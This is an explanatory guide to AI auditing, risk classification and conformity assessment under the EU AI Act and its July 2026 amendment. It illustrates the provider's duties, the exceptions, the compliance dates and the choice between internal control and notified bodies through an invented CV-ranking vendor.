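# AI auditing and risk management under the EU AI Act and other recent laws

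## What AI laws ask companies to prove, and to whom

AI auditing means systematically checking an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. AI risk management is the broader work of identifying what harm a system could do, reducing that harm, and watching for it once people rely on the system. For most software, companies did these things voluntarily or not at all until lawmakers began to require them. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most extensive of the new laws. Several US states and Asian countries have also passed AI laws.

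Regulators across the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations for AI, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, while the EU opted for binding rules. Unlike guidelines, binding rules call for evidence of compliance, such as test results and a signed declaration, and for an authority with the power to demand it. For this, the EU borrowed the method it already used for toys, machinery and medical equipment.

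### How EU product-safety law works

The method is called the New Legislative Framework, and its visible sign is the CE mark on products such as phone chargers and toys. The framework dates from 2008, when the EU adopted two acts as a package, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Decision No 768/2008/EC contains model provisions that lawmakers reuse in each product law, including procedures for checking products and rules for the bodies that check them. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 covers accreditation, the formal confirmation that such a body is competent.

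*The Blue Guide*, a European Commission presentation (Deli-Vidács, 2024), traces the underlying idea to the "New Approach" of 1985. Before then, European product laws spelled out the technical detail themselves. Under the New Approach, the law states only "essential requirements", meaning the level of protection a product must give, and technical standards supply the detail. For example, toy law requires that toys for very young children contain no parts small enough to choke on. A European standard describes a small cylinder, and a toy fails if any part fits inside it.

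Harmonised standards are standards that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following these standards is voluntary, but a manufacturer that uses another method has to show that the method is good enough.

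Before selling the product, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the product meets the requirements. Each product law offers one or more such procedures. As Deli-Vidács explains, lawmakers prefer procedures without a third party for products of low to medium risk. For riskier products, they can require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The manufacturer then declares that the product conforms and affixes the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities check products already on the market. These checks can range from a review of the paperwork to a full laboratory examination.

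The CE mark is therefore the manufacturer's own statement. The Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025) reports that a 2022 evaluation of the framework found the mark valuable and generally effective, but that consumer organisations still worry that the public mistakes it for a quality or certification symbol. The Commission has been consulting on changes to the framework, and the consumer federation BEUC, which published *Towards the EU Product Act*, is already lobbying over the law that is to follow. Some of the general rules may therefore change while companies are still learning to apply them to AI.

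The Blue Guide is the Commission's handbook on the system. It is not legally binding, but ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) calls it key to interpreting the rules. Readers can often find the origin of the AI Act's terms there.

### From products to software that affects rights

The AI Act applies this sequence to software. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems must meet the full set of requirements. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, companies must be open with the people who encounter them, and for the remaining systems they have almost no duties. A system counts as high-risk either through product-safety law (Annex I) or because Annex III lists its use. Annex III includes recruitment, for which the Commission gives CV-sorting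 software as an example.

Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III contains its equivalent of the essential requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. European standards are to supply the detail. The provider carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and affixes a CE mark, and authorities can inspect afterwards.

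This product-safety approach suits toys better than software that affects people's rights. In arguing for the Act, the Commission says that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant was treated unfairly. A laboratory can find a choking hazard by testing a single toy, but discrimination in hiring usually shows up only when someone compares outcomes across many applicants. It has no equivalent of the standard cylinder used to test toys for small parts. The Act obliges providers to look for and correct biases that are likely to lead to discrimination, but it doesn't set an acceptable difference between groups, so someone has to choose a figure and defend it.

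The harm also depends on the user. The chain of responsibility that Deli-Vidács describes for ordinary products runs from the manufacturer through importers and distributors, and ends before the customer. An employer, however, can misuse a sound ranking tool, for instance by rejecting everyone below an arbitrary rank without reading their CVs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (below, the 2026 amendment), amended the AI Act in July 2026. In its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, the lawmakers acknowledge that harmful biases can result from the actions of a system's users as well as its builders. The Act therefore gives professional users duties of their own.

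Software also changes after the sale. The Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters what the system is for.

### Who the parties are

An invented vendor with 60 staff and a turnover of €12 million illustrates the roles. It sells employers in the EU and New York City a CV-ranking tool built on a language model that it buys from another firm. The vendor's test set holds 3,600 applications, 2,000 from men and 1,600 from women.

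Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the vendor is the **provider** because it develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider bears most of the burden of proof. What it must prove depends on the system's intended purpose, which the vendor defines in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the vendor promises in a brochure that the tool will pick the best candidates, it cannot easily claim in its technical file that the tool only tidies up CVs.

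The employers are **deployers**, meaning they use the system under their own authority in the course of their work. The firm that supplies the language model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' systems. The vendor is still responsible for the finished tool, including behaviour that comes from a model it did not train and cannot fully inspect.

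With 60 staff, the vendor is a medium-sized enterprise under the EU's definition (up to 249 staff and €50 million in turnover), provided that no larger group owns it. The law lets it complete some paperwork in a simplified form, but its tool must meet the same requirements as a large company's.

The EU AI Act requires an assessment by a **notified body** only for some systems, mainly certain biometric ones and products whose own safety laws already require an outside check. For a CV-ranking tool, the Act requires internal control, meaning the vendor carries out the conformity assessment itself. The vendor does not have to submit its file to any authority for approval before selling the tool, but it must assemble the evidence, sign for it, and keep it ready in case an authority inspects it.

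That inspector would come from a **market surveillance authority**, the national body that can demand documents and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. A rejected applicant has no part in the assessment but can complain to this authority. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce equality law, can also obtain the documents they need through the authority. An equality body looking into an employer's hiring could therefore read the vendor's test results.

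The **AI Office**, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The European Union's 2026 amendment also made it the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and the administration of justice. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its corporate group. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

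A national authority supervises the invented vendor's CV-ranking tool because the vendor bought its model from an unrelated firm. The AI Office supervises the model. If the model's developer launched its own CV-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool too, even though it would do the same job for the same employers. National authorities would supervise the employers whichever tool they used.

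### Assessment, certification and audit

People in the industry use "audit", "certification" and "assessment" loosely, and a company can mislead its customers, sometimes unintentionally, by using the wrong term.

A high-risk system must undergo a legal conformity assessment, which uses criteria set by law to determine whether that particular system meets the requirements of the AI Act. The assessment has the same legal status whoever performs it. When the CV vendor checks its own tool under internal control, that is a full conformity assessment, and the vendor faces legal consequences if it gets it wrong.

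Voluntary certification is done under a contract. The vendor might pay a certification company to check it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate would show that the vendor has policies, responsibilities and reviews in place. It would not show that the tool ranks women's applications fairly, replace the conformity assessment, or give the tool a presumption of conformity. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025) similarly says that companies can use the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models as a practical tool for compliance, but that only harmonised standards carry the presumption.

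"Audit" is the broadest of these words, and the first thing to ask about an audit is who carried it out and who chose the criteria. The vendor's own staff can see everything, including the code and the failed experiments, but their employer has an interest in the result. A customer's auditors see only what the contract allows and tend to look for whatever could get the customer into trouble. An independent auditor has no stake in the product, though the company under audit often pays the fee and sets the scope.

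Some laws require an independent audit. New York City requires one for bias in certain automated hiring tools. In the EU, the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online services, requires audits of very large online platforms. The recitals of the 2026 amendment make those audits and the platforms' own risk assessments the starting point for examining AI systems built into such platforms. The AI Office may also appoint outside auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises. Because the regulator chooses these auditors, there is less reason to doubt their results than when a company picks its own.

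The CV vendor could easily end up with one document of each kind: a declaration of conformity for the EU, an ISO certificate for its website, a large customer's audit report, and a bias audit for New York. A good result in one does not imply a good result in the others. The New York audit, for example, compares how the tool treats different groups of candidates but does not test whether the tool withstands tampering.

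### When the duties apply

The EU is phasing in the AI Act over several years, and the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. EPRS says the EU adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal text is dated 8 July 2026 and records votes by the Parliament and the Council in June. The EU published the amendment on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

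The dates below come from the Official Journal, except those for provisions the amendment did not change, which come from the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, but its duties do not yet apply |
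| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty to support staff's AI literacy, and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose AI models, governance and penalties (except fines on providers of those models) |
| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including transparency duties; enforcement begins for general-purpose models |
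| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; generators of synthetic content already on the market before 2 August 2026 must mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | Member states must have regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) in operation; general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
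| **2 December 2027** | **Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III, including recruitment tools** |
| **2 August 2028** | **Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I, the product-safety route** |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems (Annex X) must comply, if in use or on the market before 2 August 2027 |

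In December 2026, the CV vendor is already subject to the bans and the literacy duty, and it has a year before the high-risk requirements apply to its tool.

A vendor may have longer to comply if its system is already on the market before the relevant date, because the high-risk rules then apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Ordinary product law applies according to the date each individual item reaches the market, but the 2026 amendment uses the date of the first unit of a given "type and model". If the vendor sells its first copy before 2 December 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it can keep selling copies without meeting the new requirements. If it changes the design significantly, all the requirements apply, including the conformity assessment.

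This exemption may be of little use to a company selling AI software. The amendment does not define "significant", so the company may lose the exemption when its supplier replaces the underlying language model, which can happen every few months. The exemption also ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A vendor that markets its tool to city councils as well as private employers must comply by then, even if it never changes the code.

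## Deciding whether a system is high-risk and who is responsible

The provider decides whether its own system is high-risk. No authority confirms this decision in advance, but a market surveillance authority can later reject it. An auditor therefore usually begins by asking how the provider reached the decision and what it recorded at the time. The questions follow a set order, and some answers make the rest unnecessary.

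| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system within the Act's scope (Articles 2 and 3)? | Continue | The Act does not apply |
| Does it involve a banned practice (Article 5)? | Nobody may sell or use it for that practice in the EU | Continue |
| Is it a product under Annex I, or a safety component of one, and does that product need an outside assessment (Article 6(1))? | High-risk, with no exception | Continue |
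| Does Annex III list its intended use (Article 6(2))? | Continue | Not high-risk |
| Does an exception apply, and does the system avoid profiling people (Article 6(3))? | Not high-risk, but the provider must document its reasons and register the system | High-risk |

The transparency duties of Article 50 are separate and can apply to a system whatever its classification.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that it missed the date and released a draft on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published that version by early December. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, dated 24 November,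 does not report that the guidelines have been adopted. The Commission intends to consult the AI Board, a group of member states' representatives, before adopting them, but Uuk's account of the Board's 18 November meeting does not mention them.

Companies are therefore working from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whose examples may still change. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects inspectors to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that disagrees with it should keep a record of its reasons.

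### Scope and banned practices

Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. An employer's script that rejects every applicant without a driving licence is therefore not an AI system, and only other laws, such as those against discrimination, apply to it. The CV-ranking tool is an AI system because it uses a language model to assess how well an application fits a vacancy.

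The Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers companies elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU. A New York employer that uses the CV-ranking tool to fill jobs in New York has no duties under the Act, but it would have some if it used the tool to choose staff for an office in Dublin. Article 2 exempts military and national security systems, systems built solely for scientific research, and private use.

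Next come the nine bans, which the European Commission's overview lists in full:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
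- generating non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material

The ban most likely to affect a recruitment vendor is the one on emotion recognition, which the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices extend to job applicants. It applies only to systems that use biometric data, meaning data drawn from a person's body or behaviour. The Commission's draft classification guidelines count facial expressions and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the wording of a text. The ban therefore does not apply to the CV-ranking tool, which reads only text. If the vendor added a video interview that inferred nervousness from candidates' faces, it could not lawfully sell that feature to employers in the EU, regardless of any testing or human oversight.

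Under the newest ban, which the European Union added in its 2026 amendment, a provider may not sell a system meant to produce the prohibited sexual material. A provider also breaks the ban if a system it sells foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable measures to prevent this. The provider of an ordinary image generator therefore needs evidence that its filters work, including against known ways around them. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to produce such material, so accidental output does not count.

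### Products and their safety components

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts or toys, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment. For cars, aircraft and now machinery, the sector's own law is to set the AI requirements instead.

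The 2026 amendment rewrote the definition of "safety component" because lawmakers feared that the old wording made too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, convenience or quality control does not qualify. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's draft for Annex I similarly excludes comfort or optimisation functions whose failure is unlikely to endanger anyone.

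In a lift, software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, while software that assigns cars to shorten the wait does not. In a gas boiler, software that adjusts combustion is a safety component if a malfunction could release carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save fuel. The provider therefore has to examine how the software can fail as well as what it is for.

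The amendment also clarifies that a product does not meet the second condition if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference from wireless products.

The CV-ranking tool is not part of any such product, so the vendor moves on to Annex III.

### Uses listed in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under the annex, a system in one of these areas can be high-risk only if its particular use is listed, though the Commission can amend the list. For employment, point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers managing people already at work, for instance through decisions on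 promotion or dismissal.

One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that closely matches the invented one. The Commission's tool compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, a list of the top five candidates, or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can override it, but they rely on its scores as a main input, and the Commission classes it as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* points out that the draft also protects freelancers and platform workers, so the vendor's tool would also be high-risk if customers used it to choose contractors.

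Point 4(a) does not cover advertisements that promote an employer in general, without a vacancy, or the placing of job advertisements based on a website's content rather than information about its visitors. The European Commission classifies software that writes job descriptions according to who chooses the requirements. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications and the software only drafts the text, the system can qualify for an exception. If the software decides which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk, because those qualifications affect who gets hired.

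According to the Commission, a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, though vendors often argue otherwise. A human reviewer does not change the tool's purpose, and human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. The reviewer's role can matter only as evidence that the system's own task is minor enough for an exception.

Another common error is to rely on a disclaimer. Suppose the vendor's terms of service prohibited customers from using the tool for hiring decisions, but its website showed a recruiter opening a list of the five best candidates. The European Commission considers a disclaimer alone insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. An auditor can check for this by reading the advertisements, demonstrations and contracts alongside the technical file.

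If a provider presents a general-purpose system, such as an office assistant, as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would go further and treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider could contest this, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. A company that has never marketed its writing assistant for recruitment could fairly say that it did not specify that use. For now, it is safer for providers to name the excluded uses and keep to the exclusion in every document.

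### The exceptions and the rule on profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk, even though Annex III lists its use, if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
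- It performs a preparatory task before an assessment, such as indexing files.

Meeting one of the four conditions is enough, and the European Commission does not require separate proof that the system is harmless. But it says all four must be read narrowly, in light of the general condition that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is therefore procedural, but marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" is not. A system does preparatory work when it gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but not when it recommends an outcome for the case. Software that checks a person's decision and proposes a substantially different one does not count as improving that decision.

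A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exceptions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement about them.

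The people profiled can be recruiters rather than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses a system to find hiring decisions that depart from its past practice. The system could qualify under the third exception, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

The CV-ranking tool does not qualify for the exemption, for two reasons. Ranking applicants is an evaluation, which is neither procedural nor preparatory, and predicting how well a person would do a job is profiling. The second reason is stronger because it would still apply if the vendor described the ranking as advice or showed employers broad bands instead of scores. The tool is therefore high-risk, and the vendor must meet the full set of requirements.

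A provider also cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The Commission would assess components together if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same principle to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of linked actions. For example, one agent might search professional networking sites, a second might extract work histories, and a third might draft a shortlist. If the provider configured them to fill vacancies together, they form one high-risk system, even if the extraction step alone would qualify for an exception.

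This works well enough when the provider has arranged the steps. It gives less guidance when an employer tells a general-purpose agent to find five good candidates and the agent works out the steps itself. Classification then depends on how the provider described the agent and on whether the employer has taken over the provider's role.

### A tool that only reformats CVs

Suppose the vendor also sells a simpler product that converts CVs into a standard template. It is an AI system, but it involves no banned practice and is not part of a regulated product. Point 4(a) is relevant because the product processes job applications. But according to the European Commission, converting file formats, or sorting degrees into standard categories without giving them evaluative weight, may count as a preparatory task. The reformatting may also count as a narrow procedural task. The product processes personal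 data automatically but does not evaluate anyone, so it does not profile applicants.

The vendor can therefore use an exception, provided that it writes down its assessment before the first sale. The Commission expects four things in this document, and for the reformatter they could be quite short:

1. The intended purpose is to convert CVs into a standard layout for a recruiter to read.
2. The use falls under Annex III because the tool processes job applications during recruitment.
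3. The exceptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks apply because the tool keeps all the content and does not score, rank, select or recommend.
4. The tool does not profile because it draws no conclusions about an applicant's abilities or behaviour.

The vendor should test the third statement by comparing a sample of CVs before and after conversion, and keep the results with the assessment. A language model asked to tidy a CV may drop a career break, shorten a long list of jobs or turn a modest description into a confident one. Any of these changes could affect a recruiter's opinion of the applicant. The vendor should repeat the comparison when it adds a feature, because a feature such as a "key strengths" box would evaluate the applicant as well as reformat the CV.

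The reformatter can also lose the exception, even if it stays the same, when the vendor builds it into the ranking tool as a first stage. It then feeds the scores and becomes part of the high-risk system. The Commission would keep the exception for a procedural function linked to a high-risk system only if the function is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the individual case.

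The vendor must also register the reformatter in the EU's public database, even though it is not high-risk. In 2026, the EU shortened the registration form by removing the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. A customer, journalist or rejected applicant can therefore see which exception the vendor claims but not why. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, and a customer can ask for it before signing a contract.

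A market surveillance authority that disagrees with the classification can order the vendor to meet the high-risk requirements. If the authority finds that the vendor misclassified the tool to avoid those requirements, it can also impose a fine.

Companies found classification difficult well before the Act became law. In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, published a study that compared 106 AI systems with the draft legislation. The systems were used in company functions such as human resources, marketing and purchasing. Reviewers classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not reach a clear answer for the other 40%, so the high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

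These figures are not an estimate of how many systems on the market are high-risk today, because the sample was not random and the study came before the final text of Article 6(3), the new definition of a safety component and the Commission's examples. Those changes address several of the areas where the reviewers had difficulty, but they will help less with products that combine functions, such as a reformatter that also writes summaries.

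### Transparency duties under Article 50

Article 50, which already applies, divides its duties between providers and deployers:

| System or content | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| Systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin |
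| Permitted emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it |
| Deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content |

Exceptions to these duties include some law enforcement uses and public-interest text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission issued guidelines on the duties in July 2026, which the Croatian business daily Poslovni dnevnik covered in *Nove smjernice EK o obvezama transparentnosti kod uvođenja AI sustava* (2026).

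Applicants never interact with the CV-ranking tool, so the chatbot duty does not apply unless the vendor adds an assistant that answers their questions. The marking duty could apply if the tool writes a paragraph about each candidate. The reformatter can probably rely on an exemption for systems that do not substantially alter the input, which gives the vendor another reason to test whether conversion preserves the content.

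Article 26 requires employers to inform people when they use an Annex III high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 26, rather than Article 50, would therefore require an employer to tell a rejected applicant that a ranking tool had assessed their CV.

### How a customer or reseller becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations in three situations. The first is when it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A recruitment agency that sold the CV-ranking tool as its own product would become the provider, though the agency and the vendor may divide the obligations differently by contract.

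The second is making a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. An employer that retrained the ranking tool on its own past hiring decisions might well be making such a modification, because the vendor's test results would no longer describe the tool in use. Changing a setting that the vendor had planned for and tested would not count as one.

The third situation, and the easiest to enter by accident, arises when someone changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer does this by adding a scoring step to the CV reformatter. An employer might also ask a general-purpose assistant to rank 200 applications, although the assistant's provider clearly excludes recruitment. The employer would then probably be the provider of a high-risk system and have to carry out a conformity assessment, which its staff would not know how to do. It remains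 unsettled whether typing the request is enough to change the intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

If the assistant's provider had instead advertised it for any office task, the Commission's draft would make that provider responsible from the outset. An employer's auditor therefore needs to read the provider's usage policy and ask staff how they actually use the assistant, because a list of the software the employer has bought will not show how it is used.

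Once someone else becomes the provider of a system, the original company is no longer the provider of that system. It generally still has to give the new provider information and access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Systems already on sale

Article 111(2) exempts older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. To rely on it, the CV vendor would need proof that it lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before 2 December 2027, and a version history showing what had changed since that date. The Commission's May draft still gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026 in its passage on older systems, so a vendor that copied it would be using the wrong date.

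Under the European Union's amendment, a system loses its exemption only through changes made after the cut-off. This rewards vendors for launching a redesigned tool just before the deadline and discourages them from significantly improving it afterwards, including its fairness.

The word "significant" is undefined, and it's unclear what counts as a "unit" or a "type and model" when the vendor hosts the software and updates it for all its customers. A cautious vendor would record the reason for each update and run the same tests before and after it, so it can show an inspector how much the tool's behaviour changed. The exemption doesn't cover the bans in Article 5, which apply to both old and new systems.

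## Choosing the assessment route and the assessor

Article 43 of the AI Act sets out three routes for assessing a high-risk system. The provider assesses the system itself (internal control), a notified body assesses it, or the AI requirements become part of an assessment that the law already requires for the product. Providers can seldom choose freely, because a system's classification usually determines its route. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the July changes marked.

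Two more hypothetical products help show the differences. The first is software that infers the emotions of market research volunteers from their faces while they watch advertisements. The AI Act allows this because its ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. The second is a program that marks suspected tumours on CT scans.

| System | Why it is high-risk | Route | Assessor | Requirements apply from |
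|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | Annex III, point 4(a) | Internal control (Annex VI) | The vendor | 2 December 2027 |
| Emotion-recognition software | Annex III, point 1 | Notified-body assessment (Annex VII), at least until the standards are complete | A notified body for biometric AI | 2 December 2027 |
| Scan-reading software | Annex I, medical devices | Medical device assessment with the AI requirements added | A notified body for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

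### Internal control

Article 43(2) requires internal control for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every listed area except biometrics. Recruitment falls under point 4, so the CV vendor has to assess its own tool. It may hire a consultant to help, but it can't substitute a notified body's assessment for its own.

Annex VI consists of three checks by the provider:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
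2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the monitoring after release, are consistent with the documentation.

The comparison between the documentation and the actual work is easy to neglect. Suppose the vendor's file reports a bias test on its 3,600 applications, but the engineers switched to a newer language model a month later. The file may look complete and still describe a tool the vendor no longer sells. An auditor can catch this by comparing the model version in the test report with the version customers are using.

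Annex VI doesn't require a separate report on these checks. A vendor that expects to defend its assessment should still record who did each check, on which version of the tool, and what they found. It helps if that person did not build the tool, though in a company with 60 staff, few others may understand it.

According to the Act's recitals, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience of product safety, and the risks in areas such as hiring are different. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III areas without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control, in which providers assess their own systems, prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors could therefore keep self-assessment in place even if it works badly.

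### Biometric systems and the missing standards

The provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show that the system meets the Section 2 requirements. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are late or inadequate. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard, the provider must use a notified body. If the EU publishes a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

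In October 2026, EPRS counted one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. That standard does not let the emotion-recognition provider use internal control, because Article 43(1) concerns the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter, and quality management is a duty under Article 17, in Section 3. The provider therefore needs a notified body.

Once standards cover all the Section 2 requirements, a provider that applies those standards in full can assess its own biometric system. Some of the most sensitive systems under the Act could then reach the market without any outside assessment.

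Providers can normally choose any notified body designated for their type of system. However, if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions are to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

### What a notified body examines

Under Annex VII, the emotion-recognition provider makes two applications. One concerns its quality management system and lists every AI system the provider develops under it. The notified body decides whether the quality system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the provider later intends to change the quality system, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether the changed system needs reassessment.

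The other application concerns the product's technical documentation. The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this, remotely if appropriate. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

The notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, only if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have failed. It must give reasons for the request, and laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. A provider that bought its model from another company may not hold the parameters, so it should arrange this access in the supply contract before applying for assessment.

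If the system passes, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I systems. The provider can have it extended after a reassessment. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again, which could cost far more than correcting the paperwork.

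After issuing the certificate, the notified body periodically audits the quality system. It may also visit the premises where the provider develops and tests the AI system, and may retest certified systems. The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose, and the body decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a change requires a new assessment.

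The provider chooses and pays the body that carries out the assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised the use of private assessors with contractual ties to the companies they assess. Two rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient body. An applicant must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another body, and each body must inform the others when it refuses a certificate or a quality system approval. Neither rule prevents a provider from choosing a body with a reputation for leniency.

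Certificates can also lose their validity if the notified body that issued them stops doing assessments. A notified body that plans to stop must normally tell its clients a year ahead. The certificates can remain valid for nine months after it stops if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility, and that body must complete a full assessment within the nine months.

A buyer can check which route a provider took by looking at the CE mark. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The CV-ranking tool should carry the mark without a number. If the emotion-recognition software's mark also has no number, the buyer should ask which standards the provider applied.

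### AI inside regulated products

For products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that procedure. The notified body has the same access to data and models as in a biometric case. The European Union amended this route in July 2026 to add an assessment of the AI quality management system and the later audits. A manufacturer can build the AI procedures into the quality system it already maintains under product law.

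The scan-reading company would therefore go through one assessment. The assessor would examine the clinical evidence required by medical device law and check compliance with the AI Act's requirements, such as those for training data and human oversight. *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, confirms that the amendment leaves this integrated procedure unchanged.

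Some duplication between the AI Act and product law may be removed before the rules apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers do not have to follow the corresponding parts of the AI Act. Its guidelines on combining the two sets of requirements are due by 1 August 2027.

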